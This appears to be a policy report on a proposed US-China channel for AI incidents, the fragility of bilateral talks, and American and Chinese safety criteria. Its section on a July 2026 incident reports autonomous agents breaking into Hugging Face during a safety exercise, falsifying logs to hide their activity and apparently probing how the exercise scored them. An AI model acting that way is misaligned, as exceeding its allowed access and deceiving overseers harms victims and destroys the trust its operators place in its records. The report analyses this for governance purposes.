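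Attribution (establishing who is responsible for an attack) matters because these four kinds of event can look alike to the victim but call for very different responses. A government might accept an apology for an accident but retaliate against an attack, so it has to find out whose software did the damage, who was running it and whether anyone intended the result. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Even good technical evidence may not establish intent. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that a 2015 agreement between the two countries against commercial cyber theft depended on intent, and that neither side trusted the other to judge it.

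Karson and Koh exclude attribution from the channel, which makes sense for accusations but much less sense for admissions. "These agents are ours, and we did not send them" may be the most useful message the channel could carry, because the developer can often establish these facts much faster than the victim can.

The developer of a closed model can search its own records for the account or experiment behind an attack, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually has no record of what others do with their copies. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would often have less to share than Washington, even if both acted in good faith.

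### If the victim of the July 2026 breach had been Chinese

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the break-in happened during a safety exercise and that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report and press coverage. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

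Suppose the victim had been a similar platform in China. The six steps would have started in the wrong place, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. If the damage was serious enough to trigger China's reporting rules, the platform would have had hours to tell the authorities. Beijing would then have known that an unknown attacker had carried out a large, coordinated intrusion and falsified logs, while Washington knew nothing. Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if a Chinese model had done this to an American company, "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare", and there is little reason to think Beijing would have reacted more calmly.

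The first message would therefore have been a question from Beijing, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings. If Washington had answered honestly around 16 July, it would have said that it did not know. That answer would still have been worth sending if CAISI had then asked the American developers to search their records. OpenAI might have found its agents sooner, although nobody can say by how much.

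Even after OpenAI had identified the agents, its legal duty to report them would have been doubtful. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, but it would have applied only if the event met the state's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured. The falsified logs might have brought the case under the clause on models that deceive their developers, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the deception did not clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

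Whether the break-in would require a warning also depends on which proposed threshold is used. Triolo's trigger would plainly require one, but Chan's probably would not unless the economic damage was serious. Under Karson and Koh's definition, officials would have to decide whether the break-in endangered property enough to require a large-scale response, and they might still be debating this when the news became public.

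If Washington had decided to send the warning on 20 July, it could have said that an American company's agents had entered the platform during a test, that no government had directed them and that the company was containing them. It could have attached the times and network addresses that Chinese technicians needed to check this against their own records. Beijing would have acknowledged receipt and then asked what the agents had taken, whether anyone still had copies and how OpenAI knew that all the agents had stopped.

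The follow-up would have been the hardest part. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the real breach. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to learn how the exercise was scoring them. Beijing would have wanted this kind of evidence, since it points away from espionage. But all three organisations are American, so Chinese officials might have asked for the underlying records, which OpenAI would have been reluctant to hand over. As a compromise, the two governments could agree in advance that the victim's technicians may submit written questions and the developer must answer them by a fixed date.

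CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the case as one reason sustained communication between the US and China has become more important.

### Lessons from the Cold War

Supporters of an AI channel often compare it to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had shown both governments that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its cables. An AI channel could copy nearly all of the hotline's design. The hotline carried text, so each side had time to read and translate before answering. Operators tested it every hour, and each government supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, which let the two sides authenticate them without revealing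 their more sensitive encryption methods.

One use of the link closely resembles what LaRoche has in mind. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. Washington told Moscow over the hotline that the American aircraft heading there were only going to help the ship. The message worked because Washington commanded the aircraft and knew where they were going. With AI, a private company may be running the agents and may not know what they are doing, so a leader could give a similar assurance in good faith and be wrong.

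Ruhl also recommends the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 as a model. It required each superpower to notify the other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The notification wording would suit AI agents well because it covers events that the sender does not yet understand. The duty to make the weapon harmless would become a duty to shut the agents down.

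The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft that met at sea, such as keeping clear of each other's formations and not simulating attacks. Officers from the two navies reviewed incidents every year. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, has praised the agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States, so the idea has some appeal in Beijing. The agreement's annual reviews would transfer easily to AI, but its rules would not, because a warship flies a flag and its captain answers to a government, while an AI agent can run on rented servers in a third country with nothing to show who started it.

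The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, are the best model for the channel's daily operation. Staff in both capitals exchanged notifications around the clock, mostly routine ones about missile launches and arms-control inspections, and left crises to the leaders' hotline. Karson and Koh suggest a similar AI centre, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. Regular traffic keeps equipment and staff ready and makes an urgent message less alarming.

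The comparison is imperfect because treaties specified exactly what the nuclear centres had to report, and each side could check many of the reports with its own satellites and sensors. The centres' later use for cyber incidents, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2013, is a closer comparison. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the line to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but the two governments still disagreed about who had done what.

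### Three objections

One objection is that a warning may reveal to a rival which model failed and how an agent got past its safeguards. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information, and Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. This should be feasible in many cases, because the victim needs to know what the agents did to its network but doesn't need to know how the model works.

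Software flaws are an exception. If an agent got in through a flaw that exists in thousands of other systems, even a brief warning may show others where to look. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft argued in 2022 that this probably helped the state's hackers. American officials would therefore want to fix such a flaw at home before describing it to Beijing, and Chinese officials would probably do the same before telling Washington. A rule that lets each side report the damage first and withhold the flaw for a fixed number of days would at least prevent complete silence.

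A government could also use the channel to deceive. It might present a deliberate attack as the work of a stray agent, or send a false alarm to make the other side disconnect healthy systems. No design can rule this out, but the recipient can limit the harm by checking every message and continuing to defend its networks in the meantime. Sending a warning should not give a government immunity. A government that repeatedly blamed stray agents for attacks would soon lose credibility, and would still have to explain why it could not control its developers.

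The third objection is that Beijing might not answer, as happened when the American military called in several past crises. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for the United States to continue activities China wants stopped, such as operating close to the Chinese coast. The argument applies less obviously to AI, since a warning about an American AI agent loose in a Chinese network protects China first. But Beijing could still object that a channel makes it safer for American companies to take risks, especially while Washington refuses to slow them down.

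Freeman and McFarland also describe a call that Beijing did answer in 2020, when it feared an American attack before the US presidential election. The top US general used the call to reassure his Chinese counterpart. This suggests that Beijing answers when it badly wants information, as it probably would after an unexplained break-in.

A warning can also help without a reply. If it contains the right addresses and times, Chinese technicians can block the agents while their leaders decide whether to respond. An unanswered inquiry is worse because the victim's government has to guess who is responsible. Either government could face this problem. The United States currently has no national reporting requirement that would let it answer quickly when China asks whether an American company's agents are responsible.

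## What keeps the talks going when relations worsen?

Between August 2022 and July 2024, Beijing broke off or refused contact with Washington three times, each time citing a dispute about something else. Neither government cancelled the AI talks that began in Geneva in 2024, but the officials never met again. The new AI dialogue could fail in either of these ways.

### How earlier talks stopped

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists China's eight measures in response. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks between defence policy officials, and the maritime safety meetings that Godek and Elmgren now offer as a model for reviewing AI incidents. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs,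 crime, legal assistance and illegal migration. Unlike the military talks, which concerned forces that might meet near Taiwan, the climate talks had nothing to do with Pelosi's trip. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks and the work on drugs in November 2023.

The refused call of February 2023 followed a dispute over a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States for several days. After the US military shot it down, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Nearly a week later, the Chinese defence ministry explained that Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). Washington also cut contact when Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing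 over the balloon. The Pentagon later regretted losing a chance to calm the dispute early, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

The third case concerned nuclear arms control, which officials had discussed in November 2023. Washington wanted another round, but on 17 July 2024 the Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said that Beijing would hold off because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Before talks could resume, he said, Washington had to respect China's "core interests" and "create necessary conditions" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth about $1 billion in total. But Beijing may have been reluctant anyway and used the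 sales as a reason it could give publicly. The reporter who asked Lin about the talks mentioned that an American official had been complaining for weeks that China was declining another round and had not replied in substance to US proposals.

Neither government explained why there was no second Geneva round on AI, and accounts from those involved differ. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, similarly said the Chinese were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). In public, Beijing protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on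 AI (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024).

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that they didn't seem particularly interested. Asia Society puts most of the blame on staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the channel, with no technical institution behind it, and neither the channel nor the State Department post that had helped to lead it survived the change of administration. These explanations are compatible, because a disappointing first meeting gave few people a reason to defend the talks, and most of those people then left office. But almost all the detailed accounts come from Americans, so the Chinese side may be missing.

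### When can cooperation last?

A standard model from game theory shows why outside quarrels can damage cooperation even before they happen. Two governments meet repeatedly. In each round, each of them either cooperates, for example by reporting its incidents honestly, or defects, for example by hiding them. The model needs three payoffs:

- T is what a government gets if it defects while the other cooperates.
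- R is what each gets if both cooperate.
- P is what each gets if both defect.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so a government gains by cheating in any single round. The prospect of losing future cooperation may deter it. Suppose that once one government cheats, the other never cooperates again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one, and let q be the chance that an outside quarrel ends the talks before then. The next round matters only if it takes place, so its effective weight is w = δ(1−q).

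A government that always cooperates can expect R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−w). A government that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1−w). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

δ(1−q) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The fraction on the right grows as cheating becomes more tempting and shrinks as a breakdown becomes more painful.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.6, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. When q is 0.2, the left side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and cooperation fails. When q is 0.1, it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and cooperation can last. The threshold is q = 1/6. Both governments' patience and gains from cooperation are the same in the two cases, but they expect the talks to last ten rounds on average when q is 0.1 and only five when q is 0.2, which is too few to make cooperating better than cheating now.

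These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for the AI talks. The model also gives both governments the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead in AI, and keeps those payoffs constant, although a sudden advance could make cheating far more rewarding. It assumes that each government can see what the other did, which is often untrue of AI. It treats each government as a single decision-maker and a quarrel as a random outside event, whereas Beijing chose to suspend talks in 2022 and 2024. It doesn't allow talks to restart once they have ended, although Biden and Xi restarted them in 2023. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two governments that expect each other to cheat will still cheat.

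Some undertakings also meet the condition much more easily than others. A government gains little by breaking a promise to exchange views, so T is close to R and even a high q does little harm, but it could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on training. The dialogue agreed in September could therefore survive in a relationship too unstable to support the "joint guardrails" that Trump described in November.

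### Making a break less likely

Fixed dates are the easiest protection to arrange. In September the two governments set the next exchange for November, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Once a date is set, somebody has to cancel the meeting or explain why it didn't happen, which helps prevent the talks from fading as the Geneva talks did. A date helps less against a deliberate break. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in 2022 even though they had been held regularly for years. The September texts set no date after November. A standing rule would be better, for example that officials meet every four months and reschedule any missed session within thirty days.

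Permanent technical staff would help the talks survive a change of government. Asia Society argues that without them an endorsement by the presidents produces "a channel, not a process", since American agencies change leaders every four years and the new leaders have to learn the subject. But politics can disrupt technical offices too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the office to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has the president's trust, but only a small staff to coordinate many agencies. Technical staff will probably protect the talks only if both governments also give them written authority to keep meeting when their superiors aren't meeting.

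A narrow agenda gives the two sides fewer things to quarrel about. Center doubts that there will be a grand treaty to slow AI down and would focus on a few national-security risks where the two countries' interests coincide. Asia Society suggests that the most workable early subject may be the use of AI to make biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because neither government wants others to gain that ability. Cyberattacks are more awkward, since each government suspects the other of carrying them out. Bessent's plans were fairly narrow as well. In his speech of 10 November he also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

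A narrow agenda also reduces what either side can gain by cheating. If T falls from 5 to 4 in the example, the fraction drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and cooperation can last even at q = 0.2. But talks that cover very little are easy to give up.

Separating the talks from tariffs and chips seemed to work in September. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said then that Washington had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks, and Beijing left them out of its list of summit results. Kyle Chan of Brookings found this strange, because Xi had raised the controls regularly with Biden. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), he attributes the change to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025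 to 21% in 2026. If Chan is right, separation worked partly because Beijing had become used to the existing controls, and it might not accept new ones.

Keeping chips out of the AI talks would not have prevented any of the three breaks between 2022 and 2024, since two were about Taiwan and one was about a balloon. Protection against a Taiwan crisis would have to be more explicit, such as a written agreement that the incident channel stays open even if one government suspends the dialogue. Beijing might still ignore a call, as it did in 2023, but the agreement would let it suspend the dialogue in protest without also cutting off warnings about stray AI agents.

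Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together experts who do not speak for their governments. It cannot prevent a break, but it can keep people in contact during one. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, who draw on seven years of such talks about AI and national security, a period that includes all four failures described above. These meetings can also help prepare for official talks. Soon after the official Geneva meeting, DefenseScoop (2024) quoted the view that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the list of results from the 2023 summit without Track 2. The claim is plausible but hard to test, and people who take part in unofficial talks have an interest in believing it.

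Scientists from both countries have used unofficial meetings to propose red lines for AI that officials might have found too risky to suggest. But experts cannot commit a government or send an urgent official warning. In a crisis, they help mainly by knowing whom to ask on the other side and what the technical terms mean, so officials do not have to start again when they are ready to talk.

### The November chip rule as a test

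On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips and tightened exports to five third countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without the restrictions China could have got nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Some American and Chinese observers agree that the rule had more to do with politics in Washington than with the AI talks. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed it to the scandal around Jensen Huang. Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of working for Chinese intelligence (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Beijing rejects the spying claim. In the terms of the model, this was an outside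 quarrel that came at a bad moment.

Beijing said that the new US rule on AI chips "runs counter to the consensus" between the two governments. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes that consensus as a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. The Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also urged the United States to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi then greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The presidents met as planned on 19 November, three days after the rule's release.

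This is encouraging, but it was not a very hard test. China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, and cancelling on Trump would have spoiled its own summit. The two governments have also kept meeting after earlier chip restrictions. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, and Biden and Xi met in Bali about five weeks later. The rule may also have been designed to avoid a break. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* judged that Washington had calibrated it to avoid antagonising China too much. Finally, one success is weak evidence about q, because even if q were 0.2, the talks would have an 80% chance of surviving any one round.

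The presidents met, but it is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI session that many had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported before the summit that Bessent would meet Vice-Premier He Lifeng to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the incident channel. If a dispute over chips took time away from that conversation, the rule did some damage that was not visible in the warm welcome.

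Beijing may have had a better way to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Restricting minerals hurts American companies far more than cancelling talks on AI risks would. This may make the AI talks safer from cancellation than the military talks were in 2022, at least in disputes about trade and technology. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test, and the new dialogue has not faced one.

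### The case for using chips as leverage

Some people in Washington would prefer not to separate the subjects. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says export controls upset Beijing more than anything except perhaps Taiwan, so an American negotiator who leaves them out gives up strong leverage. The Los Angeles Times says winning the November rule strengthened Bessent's position before he met Chinese officials.

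The model gives this argument some support. Suppose that a government that cheats on an AI agreement also loses access to chips or minerals, so that P falls from 1 to 0. The fraction drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and cooperation can then last at q = 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is above 0.4. But linkage also means that any quarrel over chips or minerals can end the AI talks. If this raises q to 0.4, the left side falls to 0.36 and cooperation fails again. With these numbers, cooperation can last under linkage only if q is at most one in three.

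For chips to work as leverage, Washington would also have to be willing to relax a control if China behaved well, and it has shown little sign of this. Greer ruled out negotiating over security controls, and the November rule includes no concession to China in return for safer models. Trump did suggest on Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only because they would no longer be the most advanced by then. A penalty that stays in force whatever China does gives it no reason to cooperate on safety. If Washington did start trading chips for safety commitments, it would have to accept that Beijing could set its own conditions for cooperating on safety, as it did when it made nuclear talks depend on arms sales to Taiwan.

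### Does talking help the country that is behind?

Another objection is that China, because it is behind, could use the talks to ask for time to catch up, obtain concessions and close the gap during the delay. The Los Angeles Times calls this a familiar pattern, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with the Obama administration on cyber theft, which Washington came to think had put American companies at a disadvantage. Center adds that Beijing might see American companies' own warnings about AI as an opportunity to keep selling its models around the world while the United States argued about safety.

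For now this objection is overstated, because the September undertakings do not slow any American developer. China gains no time from an exchange of views while American companies continue to train new models. The objection becomes serious if the "joint guardrails" restrict training or release, since a limit that both countries observed would hold back the leader more than the follower. Center answers that Washington should be able to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to. That would deal with cheating, but an equal limit would still hold back the leader more.

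Beijing has the opposite fear. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If the leading and trailing sides each suspect the other of using talks to gain an advantage, they cannot both be right about every proposal, so it makes more sense to judge each proposal by its terms.

Washington would also lose information by refusing to talk. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue that the talks help Washington see China's progress, risks and weaknesses. China gets a similar view of the United States, but American companies publish a lot about their models and accidents, so Washington may have more to learn from the talks than Beijing does.

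### After Trump and Xi

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That assurance can last only until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and possibly not that long. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. GZERO Media expected Congress to add export controls to the annual defence bill, probably in December, when the presidents also plan to meet in Miami. Trump can slow down his own officials, as he did for months with the November rule, but he has less control over Congress.

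Still, presidents are useful for restarting talks. It took a summit to bring back the military talks that China cancelled in 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear decisions even though the Geneva officials had not met again. Xi calls the role of such meetings "irreplaceable". But leaders' meetings need regular talks between officials to support them. An AI dialogue with its own staff and a published calendar would be easier for a new president to keep than one that relied only on two leaders' goodwill. A new administration would also have to decide to close it, whereas the Trump team could let the Geneva talks lapse in 2025 without deciding anything.

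### How much can the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reports. He thinks the competition complicates any talks because China believes it can catch up, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Chinese analysts tend to be more hopeful about the long run and to see the obstacle as lying in Washington. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), published soon after the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and said the summit had put the subject in a more pragmatic framework. After the chip rule, Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*) that domestic pressure and power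 struggles between departments were driving American policy. If so, the limit McGuire describes could change when American politics changes.

Chen's account of the rule's timing is plausible, since Doshi and the Los Angeles Times also trace it to a scandal and to divisions inside the administration. He is less convincing about the underlying policy, because Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 under presidents of both parties. This suggests that the rivalry would outlast any quarrel between departments. Chinese optimists also have to explain why Beijing itself suspended talks over another issue.

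McGuire is probably right to be pessimistic about limits on what developers may build, because each side has a lot to gain from cheating and neither is sure the talks will last. He may be too pessimistic about smaller steps. The two governments could publish a calendar for the talks, name permanent staff and promise to keep the incident channel open during a dispute, without either having to slow its AI development.

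## Where do American and Chinese safety criteria agree and differ?

American and Chinese safety criteria cover many of the same dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. They differ mainly in what they measure and who can enforce them. Most of China's binding national rules govern what public AI services may generate. American developers have written more detailed criteria for dangerous abilities, but federal law does not require them to comply.

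The two governments could agree on a list of dangers fairly easily. Agreeing on a limit would be harder, because it would need a test that both sides understand the same way and somebody in each country with the power to enforce the limit.

### The American side

The US federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, which has four layers, is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

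The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's wording. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor will check that this monitoring works. A board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

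The accord does not define a dangerous ability or specify when a company should stop. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Two companies could both comply while applying quite different limits.

The White House added deadlines after officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By then they should also announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models' "alignment", meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. The White House statement, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), mentions cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas to monitor. Minimum internal standards are due by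 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These standards would be the first real safety criteria under the accord, but Chinese officials could compare them with China's criteria only if the companies published them.

A separate federal process deals with cyber ability alone. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licence or permit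 requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which may explain why the order's threshold leaves out biology and loss of control.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There is good reason to keep cyber tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test, but Beijing cannot adopt an American threshold without knowing what it is.

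CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, works on a wider range of dangers than the NSA process does. With the data company Scale AI, it has produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. However, CAISI has a budget of only $10 million and no permanent director, and has not resumed publishing its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

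The binding American criteria come from the states. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's own thresholds partly enforceable, although the company still chooses them. New York's law will add similar duties from January 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed federal standards with independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it now that her party has won the Senate, but Trump could veto a bill.

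The most specific American thresholds are those the developers set for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a typical set. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its interactive guidance would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. The threshold for AI research concerns models that could replace human researchers altogether. The first two are based on what testers call "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do with other public tools.

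### The Chinese side

China's main binding rule on generative AI is a set of interim measures in force since August 2023. The internet regulator, the CAC, issued them with six other government bodies. AI services offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, generate calls to overthrow the state. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the CAC (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can order it to suspend its service.

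The measures do not apply to research that a company keeps away from the public. If a Chinese developer's agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer would not violate the measures, though it might violate China's cybersecurity laws. California's law goes further on this point by requiring large developers to manage risks from their internal use of frontier models.

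The AI Safety Governance Framework is the central government document on dangers beyond content. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafts it as non-binding guidance under the CAC's direction. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, refined the list of risks and introduced graded risk levels, according to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025). Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that government drafters worked on it with research organisations and leading companies. Chinese developers therefore have some say in the guidance they receive.

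TC260 replaced it with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use and wider effects on society. The preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The longest appendix covers agents. But the framework is not a plan to slow AI down, since its opening principles call innovation and development the "first priority".

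The closest Chinese equivalent to the American developers' thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model below the yellow line needs only routine safeguards, one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, and one above the red line should not be developed or released further for now. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the yellow line, presents it as an extension of existing safety policies, including Anthropic's. At least some Chinese criteria therefore resemble American ones because Chinese researchers built on them.

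The laboratory used the framework to test existing models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. These results are more than a year old, and the cyber finding in particular is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

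Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. An industry alliance published safety commitments in December 2024, and a July 2025 revision added commitments on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, as ITHome reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing.

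Most of the changes in 2026 concern what AI systems do on users' behalf or how they affect users. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety (Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*). Rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin.

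In November, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a framework for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three contributors from Z.AI and five from Concordia. Involving a company that releases such models is a useful step beyond a research institute's proposal, although the framework does not bind other Chinese developers.

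### The two sets side by side

The table counts a rule as enforceable only if somebody outside the company can impose a penalty or stop a service.

| Subject | United States | Who sets and enforces it | China | Who sets and enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Classified threshold for cyber ability; developers' own thresholds | NSA and developers set them; no federal enforcement | Guidance on automated attacks; yellow and red lines | TC260 and Shanghai AI Laboratory set them; not enforceable |
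| Biological and chemical misuse | Developers' thresholds for help to non-experts | Developers set them; California can make large developers follow what they publish | Hazardous chemicals tested as illegal content; yellow and red lines | CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory set the tests; regulators can act on illegal content |
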